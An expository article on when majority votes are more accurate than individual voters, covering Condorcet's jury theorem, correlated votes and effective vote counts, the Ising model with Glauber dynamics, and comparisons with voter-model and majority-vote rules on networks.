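# Voting on networks, the Ising model and the accuracy of majorities

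## When is a majority more accurate than its members?

Some questions that people settle by vote have a true answer. Juries vote on whether a defendant committed a crime, engineers on whether a bridge is safe, and doctors on whether a scan shows a tumour. Each member has some evidence but may be wrong, and the side with more than half of the votes wins. The mathematical study of such votes goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority will be right. He assumed that voters decide independently, but real voters talk, read the same newspapers and look at what their friends think. Physicists and social scientists have modelled such voters as particles that line up with their neighbours. One example is the Ising model, the standard model of how a magnet becomes magnetised.

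Suppose n voters face a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, with n odd so that ties cannot happen. Each voter starts with a private signal, which is the voter's own evidence about the answer before seeing anyone else's vote. A network records who sees whose vote, and voters may change their minds after seeing their neighbours' votes. Individual accuracy, written p, is the probability that a randomly chosen voter votes for the true answer, after any social influence. Majority accuracy is the probability that more than half of the final votes are for the true answer. Condorcet solved the case in which no voter sees another's vote, so votes follow private signals.

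### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same accuracy, that it is above one half, and that votes are independent. Independence means that once the true answer is fixed, learning that one voter is right does not change the odds that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy increases as the group grows, tending to 1 as the number of voters rises without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out these results in modern form.

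The first part has a short proof. Two voters who join the group can change the result only if the margin was one vote. They correct a wrong result if the right side was one vote behind and both vote right, and they overturn a right result if it was one vote ahead and both vote wrong. The ratio of the first probability to the second is p to 1 − p, so adding two voters makes the majority more accurate when p is above one half and less accurate when p is below it. The second part follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes approaches p as the group grows, and p is above one half.

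With an individual accuracy of 0.6, three voters reach a majority accuracy of 0.65, 11 voters about 0.75 and 101 voters about 0.98. With an individual accuracy of 0.51, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 0.98, because majority accuracy depends mainly on (p − ½)√n, where p is the individual accuracy and n the number of voters. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews results showing that majority accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows when voters are not equally good, provided their average accuracy stays a fixed distance above one half. The result that adding voters raises majority accuracy holds less generally, since a newcomer who is much worse than the existing members can lower it.

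Real groups violate the independence assumption more often than any other, and a secret ballot does not restore independence. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witness, and if the witness lied well, they will tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared circumstances, such as a hot and noisy room, as common causes of correlation between votes, and notes that this correlation is usually positive.

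### How many votes are there really?

Suppose that every pair of voters has the same correlation ρ between being right. At ρ = 0 the votes are independent and at ρ = 1 they are all identical. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard derivation of what this does to the count. Write each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single vote has variance p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding all this up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

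p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two agree when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and this m is the effective number of votes. At ρ = 0.1, 101 votes count as about 9. Adding more people hardly helps, because m can never pass 1/ρ, which here is 10; *Odds Law* (2026) makes the same point with a committee of a thousand.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts the effective number into a majority accuracy by treating the vote share as if it followed a bell curve with the right mean and variance. For 101 voters with p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, this gives an accuracy of about 0.73, compared with 0.98 for independent voters. The approximation is a reasonable first guess, but it can be badly wrong because majority accuracy depends on how often the vote share falls below one half, and the variance measures only how far the share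 tends to stray from its mean.

With three voters, the chance that at least two are right equals three times the chance that a given pair is right, minus twice the chance that all three are. Individual accuracy and pairwise correlation determine the first chance but not the second, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, points out. If p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, both members of a given pair are right with probability 0.48, but the chance that all three voters are right can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.48, so majority accuracy can be anywhere from 0.72 down to 0.48. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) uses a model in which votes have pairwise correlations but no higher-order ones. Its formula gives a majority accuracy of 0.576 for this case, which is lower than each member's accuracy of 0.6.

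According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that different patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies, and worked out how to compute the best and worst cases. The range of possible accuracies is wide in larger groups too. Each row below describes 101 voters with an individual accuracy of 0.6 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, up to rounding.

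| How the votes depend on one another | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| On a quarter of questions 89 voters are right, on the rest 51 | 1.00 |
| On a tenth of questions all voters copy one vote, on the rest they are independent | 0.94 |
| Some questions are easier than others, and accuracy varies smoothly between them | 0.73 |
| Each voter copies the same leader with probability 0.32 | 0.61 |
| On three questions in ten 86 voters are right, on the rest 50 | 0.30 |

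The first and last rows are contrived (chance picks which voters are right), and they differ mainly in whether the usual count is 51 or 50. The middle three are models that people use. McCaul (2026), in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, considers groups whose members all share one input on a fixed fraction of votes. The smooth variation is the beta-binomial distribution, which Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, derive from a symmetry assumption about the correlations. The leader comes from a 1989 model by Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Yung Tong, in which the leader is exactly as accurate as everyone else. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if each voter copies such a leader with probability π, the pairwise correlation is π².

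The leader does so much damage because the same person misleads everybody at once. When the leader is wrong, each voter's accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.41, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. *Odds Law* contains a theorem for voters who are independent given whatever they have in common. As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the chance that the common factor pushes individual accuracy below one half. With p = 0.6, if voters copy the leader less than one time in six, their accuracy stays above one half even when the leader is wrong, and majority accuracy tends to 1. If they copy at just under that rate, the correlation stays just under 0.028 as the group grows, and the effective number of votes never passes about 36. Majority accuracy can therefore tend to 1 even when the effective number of votes is bounded.

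### When do large groups still get it right?

Voters' accuracies and correlations are enough to give a lower bound on majority accuracy. Krishna Ladha proved one in 1992, and Arrhenius and Markström restate it. If the expected number of right votes exceeds n/2 by d, and the variance of the number of right votes is σ², then majority accuracy is at least d²/(σ² + d²). For 101 independent voters with p = 0.6, this bound is 0.81, while the actual accuracy is 0.98. With ρ = 0.1 the bound is only 0.28, but the majority accuracy in the last row of the table is close to that.

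Negative correlation improves the guarantee because when one voter is wrong, another tends to be right. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case in which, on every vote, a bare majority chosen at random is right and everyone else is wrong. With 101 voters, individual accuracy would be 51/101, barely better than a coin toss, and majority accuracy would be 1.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends Ladha's result to many voting rules and to groups that grow without limit. The key condition is that the average covariance between voters vanishes as the group grows. In the variance formula, the part that comes from individual votes always shrinks like 1/n, leaving the average covariance over all pairs. If that also goes to zero, the vote share settles on its expected value, and the majority is right provided the expected share stays a fixed distance above one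 half. The covariance is between errors, measured with the true answer held fixed, so two voters who are always right have zero covariance even though they always agree.

The condition can hold even when voters influence each other strongly, provided the influence stays local. Pivato considers networks in which votes are correlated only between direct neighbours, and shows that the condition holds as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. If a million voters were split into separate circles of 101, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each circle and none between circles, the effective number of votes would still be about 19,600. If every pair of voters had a correlation of 0.1 instead, it would be about 10.

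Vanishing covariance is sufficient for this result but not necessary, as the weak leader has already shown. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir, 2008) looks for the exact conditions under which majority accuracy tends to 1, and constructs a family of exceptions. In the simplest, slightly more than half of the voters are always right and all the others cast identical votes. The majority is therefore never wrong, even though the identical votes keep the average covariance from vanishing as the group grows. The paper also proves that majority accuracy can tend to 1 only if average individual accuracy is, in the long run, at least one half plus the variance of the vote share. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.1, that variance settles at 0.024, so the required accuracy is 0.524. Individual accuracy is well above this, but that does not guarantee a perfect majority, since only some of the patterns in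 the table lead to one.

### Accuracy and agreement

Individual accuracy, majority accuracy and consensus can move in different directions. When people judge better after talking, their majority can still become less accurate, and a group can agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose 101 independent voters with an accuracy of 0.6 discover that one of them is an expert who is right 80% of the time, and they all copy the expert's vote. Individual accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but majority accuracy falls from 0.98 to 0.8. The vote is now unanimous, whereas a typical result before was 61 to 40. Anyone who measured only the average voter's accuracy would call this a success, and anyone who judged by the margin would trust the unanimous vote more, although the split vote was much better evidence.

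Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured something similar in nine language models from 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. The comparison is imperfect because there were three possible answers instead of two, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who may have erred. But Kohli found much the same on a task with two answers, where the panel had about 2.5 effective votes and did slightly worse than its best member.

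Agreement is therefore weak evidence until we know how it came about, which we cannot infer from ρ. The value of ρ also changes when people gain or lose contacts, when they give their neighbours' votes more or less weight, and often when the group grows. To calculate how often the majority is right from who sees whom, we need a rule for how voters respond to their neighbours' votes. The rule must give a probability for every possible pattern of votes, not only for pairs. The Ising model contains such a rule.

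## What is the Ising model, and which way of voting does it describe?

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet, and neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Heat works against this tendency. In very hot iron the atoms point in all directions and their magnetism cancels out, but below a certain temperature most of them line up and the whole piece can become a magnet. The Ising model simplifies this process by representing each atom as a spin, a variable that is either +1 or −1 and tends to match its neighbours.

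The German physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed the model in 1920 and gave it to his student Ernst Ising. *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) traces what followed. Ising solved the model for spins in a line and published the result in 1925. He found that such a line never becomes a magnet on its own, and wrongly argued that the same was true in three dimensions. Rudolf Peierls proved in 1936 that spins on a flat grid do line up at low temperatures, and Lars Onsager published an exact solution for the grid in 1944. Ising had meanwhile become a schoolteacher. According to *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model* (Acharyya, Holovatch and Iglói, 2026), he learned only after emigrating to the United States in 1947 that physicists had named the model after him.

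Wolfgang Weidlich first compared polarised opinions to magnets in the early 1970s, according to *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (Mullick and Sen, 2025). In the 1990s several economists reached the same formulas from theories of how people choose.

### Energy and probability

A pattern s is a list of all the spins. Its energy is

E(s) = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

where the first sum runs over all pairs of neighbours and the second over all spins. The product sᵢsⱼ is +1 if two neighbours agree and −1 if they disagree, so each agreeing pair lowers the energy by the coupling J and each disagreeing pair raises it by J. The field h is an outside pull towards +1, such as a nearby magnet.

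Energy alone does not determine how often each pattern occurs. For that, physicists use the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature. When T is high, all patterns are about equally likely, and when T is low, the patterns with the least energy dominate. Since J and h appear only divided by T, we can absorb the temperature into them and write

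P(s) = exp(J Σ sᵢsⱼ + h Σ sᵢ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula gives a probability for every possible pattern of votes, which pairwise correlations could not do. If J is zero, the formula is a product of one factor per voter, so the votes are independent, as Condorcet assumed. Each voter is then right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h)), so an accuracy of 0.6 corresponds to h = 0.203. Two such voters are both right with probability 0.36, both wrong with probability 0.16, and disagree with probability 0.48. If they influence each other with J = 0.2, these probabilities become 0.43, 0.19 and 0.38.

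| Term | In a magnet | In a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Spin (sᵢ) | Direction of one atom | One vote: +1 for the true answer, −1 for the false one |
| Coupling (J) | Tendency of two neighbouring atoms to line up | How strongly one neighbour's vote pulls a voter towards the same vote |
| Field (h) | Pull of an outside magnet | Pull towards the true answer, apart from the neighbours |
| Temperature (T) | Heat that jostles the atoms | Randomness in a voter's response |
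| Energy (E) | Physical energy of a pattern | A score that is lower when neighbours agree and when votes are right |
| Magnetisation (m) | Average of all spins | Share of right votes minus share of wrong votes |
| Equilibrium | A magnet left alone at a steady temperature | The mix of patterns after everyone has reconsidered many times |

The voters do not know which answer is +1. The field is positive if their evidence tends to favour the true answer and negative if it tends to mislead them, so only someone who knows the true answer can tell the field's sign.

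Temperature is the hardest part of the model to translate into voting terms. Fernández del Río (2011), in *Coupled Ising models and interdependent discrete choices under social influence*, takes it to cover irrationality or personal motives that the modeller has left out. Galesic and Stein (2017), in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics*, use it to measure how unreliably people perceive their neighbours' views. This second interpretation fits less well, because misperceiving other people's views should weaken J and leave h unchanged, whereas a higher temperature weakens the effect of both in the same proportion.

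### From probabilities to a voting rule

So far nobody has changed their mind. To find the behaviour that produces these probabilities, hold every vote fixed except one. The only terms that depend on voter i's vote are sᵢ(h + JS), where S is the sum of the neighbours' votes, that is, the number of neighbours who are right minus the number who are wrong. A right vote contributes a factor exp(h + JS) to the probability of the pattern, and a wrong vote contributes exp(−h − JS). The odds of a right vote are the ratio of the two, exp(2h + 2JS), so

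probability of a right vote = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h + JS)))

In 1963 the physicist Roy Glauber turned this into a process that unfolds in time. *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Levin, Luczak and Peres, 2007) defines each step as picking one spin at random and redrawing it with the probability above. In a group of voters, one person at a time reconsiders and votes again.

Whatever the votes are at the start, this process leads to the Boltzmann distribution. If two patterns differ in a single vote, the one in which that vote is right is exp(2h + 2JS) times as probable under the Boltzmann distribution as the other. The voter is also exp(2h + 2JS) times as likely to switch from wrong to right, when given the chance, as from right to wrong. The two factors cancel, so switches in the two directions are equally frequent, which physicists call detailed balance, and the probabilities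 don't change. Since the process can get from any pattern to any other, no other distribution stays unchanged.

The formula is easier to read in log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a coin toss and 0.405 for p = 0.6. A Glauber voter's log-odds of being right are 2h + 2JS. The voter's own evidence contributes 2h, each neighbour who is right adds 2J, and each neighbour who is wrong subtracts 2J. For a voter with h = 0.203, J = 0.2 and four neighbours, this gives:

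| Neighbours who are right | Log-odds of a right vote | Chance of a right vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0 | −1.19 | 0.23 |

Here 2J is 0.4, almost the same as 2h, so the voter gives one neighbour's vote about as much weight as their own evidence. Adding log-odds correctly combines independent pieces of evidence, so these weights would be about right if the neighbours had voted on their private signals alone and each was right 60% of the time. But the neighbours have also looked at their own neighbours, including this voter, so the voter counts some of the evidence more than once.

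### The same rule in economics

Economists call Glauber's formula the logit choice rule. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, study people who care about both the options and conforming to others. Suppose that voting for the true answer is worth 2h more to a voter than voting for the false one, and that each disagreement with a neighbour lowers an option's value by 2J. A random amount is then added to the value of each option, and the voter chooses the option with the higher total. If the difference between the two random amounts follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, Glauber's formula gives the exact chance of a right vote. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* also notes that the "social temperature" in physicists' opinion models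 is strictly equivalent to a logistic random term.

The model can also describe a voter who does not care about conforming for its own sake. In this reading, the private part, 2h plus the random term, is the strength of the evidence that the voter finds on looking at the question again. The random term represents chance variation in what the voter finds each time. The voter adds to this 2J for each neighbour on one side, subtracts 2J for each neighbour on the other, and votes according to the sign of the total.

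People in Brock and Durlauf's model respond to the average choice they expect, whereas Glauber voters respond to votes they can see. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, describe a later version by Ioannides in which people know others' actual choices. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, credit the economist Lawrence Blume with the link between one-at-a-time logit choice and the Boltzmann distribution.

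### What the match requires

The match between voters and magnets is exact if influence is mutual, voters reconsider one at a time, and the group has had time to settle.

Influence has to be mutual because a pair of neighbours shares a single energy term. Suppose that Ann and Bob have no evidence of their own and both vote +1. Ann switches to −1, then Bob does, then Ann switches back, then Bob does. The log-odds of the new vote against the old one are −2J for each of Ann's switches, which go against Bob's current vote, and +2J for each of Bob's, which bring him into line with Ann. The total is zero, as it must be if the log-odds reflect differences in energy, because the pair ends up where it began. If Bob ignores Ann, the log-odds of his switches are zero and the total is −4J, so no energy function fits their behaviour. Auletta and colleagues cite a theorem that four-step loops like this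 one are the only ones that need checking.

Different pairs can have different couplings, provided that each pair's coupling is the same in both directions. The natural-sounding rule that voters respond to the average of their neighbours' votes fails this condition. Someone with two friends gives each a weight of one half, while someone with fifty gives each a weight of one fiftieth. If these two people are friends, the one with fifty friends has 25 times as much influence on the other as the other has on them. Fernández del Río warns that symmetric influence may be a poor approximation for many problems in economics, sociology and politics.

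When influence is one-way, each voter still responds by the same rule, but the Boltzmann formula generally no longer gives the correct long-run probabilities. *Dynamical phase transitions in the nonreciprocal Ising model* (2024) describes each spin as lowering its own "selfish energy", with no energy for the group as a whole. Physicists therefore define such models by their updating rules, as the review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains.

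One exception is a ring of spins with no field, in which each voter watches only the neighbour on the right, with coupling J. Godrèche and Bray's calculation in *Nonequilibrium Stationary States and Phase Transitions in Directed Ising Models* (2009) implies that the long-run probabilities are those of an Ising ring in which everyone watches both neighbours with coupling J/2. *Dynamics of the directed Ising chain* (2011) finds the same long-run state for any bias between left and right, although the bias changes how the group approaches that state. Godrèche and Bray also show that no one-way rule of the type they study can produce the Ising probabilities on a three-dimensional grid.

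Simultaneous voting also breaks the match with the Ising model. Suppose Ann and Bob, the two voters from the earlier example with h = 0.203 and J = 0.2, reconsider at the same moment, each looking at the other's previous vote. In the long run each is right with probability 0.62, as when they take turns, but their votes at any given moment are independent. Both are right with probability 0.38 and both are wrong with probability 0.15, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 when they take turns. Ann's current vote reflects Bob's last one, which reflects Ann's vote before that, and this chain has no votes in common with the one that leads to Bob's current vote.

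Auletta and colleagues generalise the first half of this result. They prove that the expected margin is the same under both schedules on any bipartite network, which is one whose members can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. A square grid is bipartite because we can colour it like a chessboard. On other networks the expected margins can differ, by an amount that depends on how far the network is from being bipartite. Even when the expected margins are equal, majority accuracy can differ, because it also depends on how the votes vary together.

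### The critical point

Suppose the field is zero, so nobody has any evidence, and a large group happens to start with a majority for one side. Whether that majority lasts depends on the network and the coupling.

On a line with no field, a majority never lasts. A voter's expected vote is the chance of voting +1 minus the chance of voting −1, which is tanh(h + JS). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Each voter on the line has two neighbours, so with h = 0 the expected vote is tanh(2J) if both neighbours vote +1, −tanh(2J) if both vote −1, and zero if they disagree. In every case it equals tanh(2J) times the average of the two neighbours' votes. Since tanh(2J) is below 1 however large J is, the majority shrinks on average towards zero as voters reconsider.

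Ising's solution also covers a line with a field, where the magnetisation is

m = sinh(h) / √(sinh²(h) + exp(−4J))

and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is close to h when h is small. Without a field, m is zero. With a weak field, m is roughly h × exp(2J), so coupling can greatly amplify a little evidence on a line even though it cannot keep a majority going without any.

On a square grid, where each voter has four neighbours, a majority can sustain itself. Peierls proved this by considering the boundaries between regions of +1 and −1, an idea that *The Ising model* (2025) describes as fruitful well beyond this problem. Each disagreeing pair along a boundary multiplies the probability of a pattern by exp(−2J). On a line, a run of dissenting votes has only two ends, so a run of a million is no less likely than a run of ten. On a grid, a larger region of dissent has a longer boundary and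 so a lower probability. A longer boundary can also take more shapes, at most about three times as many for each extra step, but if J is large enough, the probability of each shape falls faster than the number of shapes grows. Peierls fixed the spins at the edge of the grid at +1 and showed that the spin in the middle is then more likely to be +1 than −1, however far away the edge is.

Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found the exact critical point of the grid in 1941, J = ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.441. At that value, a voter gives each neighbour's vote as much weight as an independent signal that is right 71% of the time.

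It also matters on the grid whether neighbours influence each other. If each voter watches only the neighbours above and to the right, the argument for the line applies, because each voter watches two others. Godrèche and Bray confirm that such a grid has no critical point under Glauber dynamics. They also study branching trees in which each voter watches only those further from the root. A lasting majority is possible there if each voter watches at least three others, but not if each watches two.

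The simplest case is a fully mixed group, in which everyone sees everyone else. Let each of the n voters have coupling K/n with every other, so that K is the total coupling. The neighbours' votes then add up to a pull of about Km on each voter, whose expected vote is tanh(Km + h). In a large group, chance deviations average out and the average vote must equal the expected one:

m = tanh(Km + h)

This is the mean-field equation. Its central idea is older than the Ising model. In 1907 Pierre Weiss assumed that the pull on each molecule in a magnet is proportional to the magnetisation of the whole. He compared the resulting curve with measurements on magnetite, a magnetic mineral, from −79 °C to 587 °C, the temperature at which its magnetism disappears.

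With no field, m = 0 always solves the equation. Near zero, tanh(Km) is close to Km, so a small majority shrinks to zero if K is below the critical value of 1. If K is above 1, it grows until the S-curve flattens. The majority settles at 83% of the votes at K = 1.2 and at 93% at K = 1.5. Either side can hold this majority, and both outcomes are equally stable. A wrong majority can remain stable under a weak field that favors the right answer. With K = 1.5 and h = 0.1, the group can settle with about 95% of the votes right or with only 10% right.

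The mean-field equation is exact for very large, fully mixed groups and approximate for others. For the square grid, where K = 4J, it puts the critical point at J = 0.25, well below the true value of 0.441. For a line, it predicts a critical point at J = 0.5, but a line has none.

How long a group takes to settle depends on which side of the critical point it is on. Levin and colleagues prove that a large, fully mixed group with no field and K below 1 needs about n ln(n)/(2(1 − K)) reconsiderations. For 101 voters and K = 0.8, that is nearly 1,200, or about 12 per voter. At K = 1 the number grows like n^(3/2), and above 1 it grows exponentially with the size of the group. Above 1, the group spends most of that time waiting for the majority to change sides, since a group that stays on one side settles about as quickly as one below the critical point. A large group above the critical point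 may therefore never reach the full Boltzmann distribution in practice. With no field, that distribution gives both sides the same chance, but the side a real group ends up on depends mostly on where it started.

### Fresh evidence and fixed evidence

A Glauber voter has redrawn noise, meaning that the randomness is new at each vote. A doctor who repeats an imperfect test before every vote behaves like this. Without seeing colleagues' votes, the doctor might be right 60% of the time, and anyone who recorded enough of the votes could work out the true answer. All voters have the same field h, and the field provides new evidence for as long as they keep voting.

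A juror who heard the trial once, by contrast, has a fixed signal, because thinking again brings no new testimony. To model such voters, we give each one a personal field hᵢ, drawn once, and let the voter choose whichever side hᵢ + JS favours. Physicists call this the random-field Ising model at zero temperature. A jury of 101 then has 101 private signals, however long it deliberates. Voters can also have both personal fields and redrawn noise, and the Boltzmann formula still holds if hᵢ replaces h. Without redrawn noise, the group stops at the first pattern in which nobody has a reason to switch, which may not be the pattern with the lowest energy.

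Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, trace the distinction to two traditions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone treated a person's preferences as varying from moment to moment, while the economist Daniel McFadden treated them as fixed but different from person to person. McFadden pointed out that the two views are formally equivalent if each person makes one choice. Gordon and colleagues reply that this is generally false once people influence one another. They find that in fully mixed groups, the two versions give the same average vote essentially only when the group is infinitely large, personal fields vary across people in the same way as the noise varies within one person, and people keep responding to the current result. If the variation is logistic, both versions then obey the mean-field equation.

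In a small group the two versions give different results, because a voter's fixed signal has already affected the votes that the voter sees. Suppose the two voters with h = 0.203 and J = 0.2 each draw the strength of their evidence only once, at the start, from the same logistic distribution as before. They vote on their own evidence and then take turns to reconsider until neither switches. Both end up right with probability 0.46 and both wrong with probability 0.23, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 under redrawn noise. They agree more often, but each is right slightly less often (0.615 instead of 0.619). A voter with weak evidence who switches to match the other now stays switched, whereas under redrawn noise that voter might switch back when reconsidering.

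## How do other rules for following neighbours differ from the Ising model?

Glauber dynamics is one of many rules voters could use to respond to their neighbours' votes. We can compare most of them by plotting the probability that a voter votes +1 against the share of neighbours who vote +1. In their basic form, these rules have no field, so they treat the two answers alike, and the truth affects the result only through voters' initial votes.

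In the voter model, a voter copies one neighbour chosen at random. If three of four neighbours vote +1, the voter does so with probability 3/4, so the probability of voting +1 plotted against the share of neighbours voting +1 is a straight line. In majority dynamics, each voter adopts the majority vote among the neighbours, and the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. The noisy majority-vote model makes this jump smaller. In Yu (2016), *Phase transition in the majority-vote model on the Archimedean lattices*, each voter joins the majority of the neighbours with probability 1 − ε and the minority with probability ε, the noise, so the curve jumps from ε to 1 − ε. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin with probability 2ε and otherwise following the majority. Glauber dynamics gives an S-curve, which becomes steeper as J increases.

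The table shows the chance of voting +1 for a voter with four neighbours. The last two columns use the noise and the coupling that put each rule at its critical point on a square grid.

| Neighbours voting +1 | Voter model | Majority dynamics | Noisy majority-vote (ε = 0.075) | Glauber dynamics (J = 0.441) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
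| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.029 |

The shape of the curve determines how a lead changes. Suppose that 60% of a large group vote for the true answer, that each voter sees four votes drawn at random from the whole group, and that everyone reconsiders at once. The share of right votes stays at 60% in the voter model and rises to 65% under majority dynamics. With the values in the table, it rises to 63% under the noisy majority-vote model and to 62% under Glauber dynamics. Under the last three rules, an equal lead for the false answer grows just as fast.

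Noise slows or reverses this growth. In the same group, the noisy majority-vote model multiplies a small lead by 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) each time everyone reconsiders, so the lead grows if ε is below 1/6 and shrinks if ε is above 1/6.

### Where the rules coincide

On a line, each voter has two neighbours. If they disagree, a rule that treats both answers alike must give each a chance of one half, so such rules can differ only in the chance of following two neighbours who agree. This chance is 1 in the voter model and in majority dynamics, and it approaches 1 in Glauber dynamics as the temperature falls to zero. The three rules are therefore identical on a line at zero temperature, as Mullick and Sen illustrate case by case. The noisy majority-vote model on a line also matches Glauber dynamics, with J = ¼ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so it follows the Boltzmann distribution exactly.

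With more neighbours, majority dynamics is still the limit of Glauber dynamics as J grows, if tied voters toss a coin. If there is a fixed field h, a tied voter relies on their own evidence instead. When h = 0.203, a tied voter chooses the true answer 60% of the time.

The voter model is no longer a special case of Glauber dynamics once voters have four neighbours. In the voter model, a voter sides with three neighbours against one 75% of the time, and always sides with four unanimous neighbours. A Glauber voter who also sides with three against one 75% of the time will side with four unanimous neighbours only 90% of the time. This is because the log-odds are proportional to the margin, so doubling the margin from two votes to four squares the odds, from 3:1 to 9:1.

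### A family of rules on the square grid

Two numbers completely describe any rule on the square grid that treats both answers alike and depends only on the neighbours' votes. They are the chance a of siding with three neighbours against one and the chance b of siding with four who agree. Drouffe and Godrèche, in *Coarsening and persistence in a class of stochastic processes*, use this family to move continuously between the Ising and voter models.

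| Rule | Siding with three against one (a) | Siding with all four (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority dynamics | 1 | 1 |
| Voter model | 0.75 | 1 |
| Noisy majority-vote | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| Glauber dynamics | a | a² / (a² + (1 − a)²) |

The critical points of this family of rules form a line from the voter model to a rule under which voters always side with three neighbours against one but go against unanimous neighbours about 15% of the time. The critical points of Glauber dynamics and the noisy majority-vote model lie between these ends. A group can therefore keep a lasting majority even if people whose neighbours all agree dissent at random fairly often, provided that people with divided neighbours reliably follow the local majority.

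Godrèche and Picco note in *Interfaces of the two-dimensional voter model in the context of SLE* (2024) that only the Glauber rules in this family satisfy detailed balance. The others fail because neighbours can influence each other unequally. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours who follow the noisy majority-vote rule. Ann's other three neighbours all vote +1, while Bob's other three are split two to one in favour of +1. Bob's vote makes no difference to Ann, since most of her neighbours vote +1 either way, but Ann's vote affects Bob, who sees a majority if she votes +1 and a tie if she votes −1. Glauber's rule is the only one under which neighbours share a coupling, so that each shifts the other's log-odds by the same amount however their other neighbours vote.

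### How groups of like-minded voters grow

If voters for the true answer fill one half of a grid and voters for the false answer fill the other, everyone next to the straight boundary has three neighbours on their own side and one across it. Under majority dynamics nobody switches, so the boundary doesn't move. If the boundary bends, some voters have two or three neighbours across it and may switch, so corners wear away, bulges flatten and an enclosed group shrinks until it disappears. Physicists call this surface tension, as in a liquid. The process can also stop before everyone agrees, with the two sides in straight stripes.

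In the voter model, someone with one neighbour across the boundary switches a quarter of the time, so even a straight boundary becomes ragged. In *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001) simulated a large disc of one opinion surrounded by the other. The disc's edge blurred until the blurred zone was about as wide as the disc, which fell apart rather than shrinking.

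Local agreement spreads much more slowly in the voter model than under majority dynamics. The share of neighbouring pairs that disagree falls roughly as 1/√t under majority dynamics and as 1/ln t in the voter model, where t is the average number of times each voter has reconsidered. From its level at round 1,000, the share halves by about round 4,000 under majority dynamics and by about round one million in the voter model.

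Small minorities have a better chance of winning under the voter model, the slower rule, than under majority dynamics. On a grid with majority dynamics, a single right voter surrounded by wrong ones switches at the first opportunity, and the error becomes permanent. In the voter model, the expected share of right votes never changes on a grid whose edges join up so that everyone has four neighbours. Without committed voters, who never change sides, the chance that the whole group ends up right therefore equals the share who were right at the start. A lone right voter among 100 others has a 1 in 101 chance of winning them all over, and a lone wrong voter has the same chance.

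This balance is easily upset. *Effective surface-tension in the noise-reduced voter model* describes voters who keep a running count of the votes they encounter before switching. Their average vote no longer stays constant, and boundaries between groups straighten much as they do in the Ising model.

### Asking only a few neighbours

In the q-voter model, a voter asks q neighbours and switches position only if all of them disagree with the voter. Castellano and colleagues introduced this rule in *The non-linear q-voter model* (2009), with an optional chance of switching when the answers are mixed. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), several versions of the model have nearly the same name. With q = 1, all of them reduce to the voter model.

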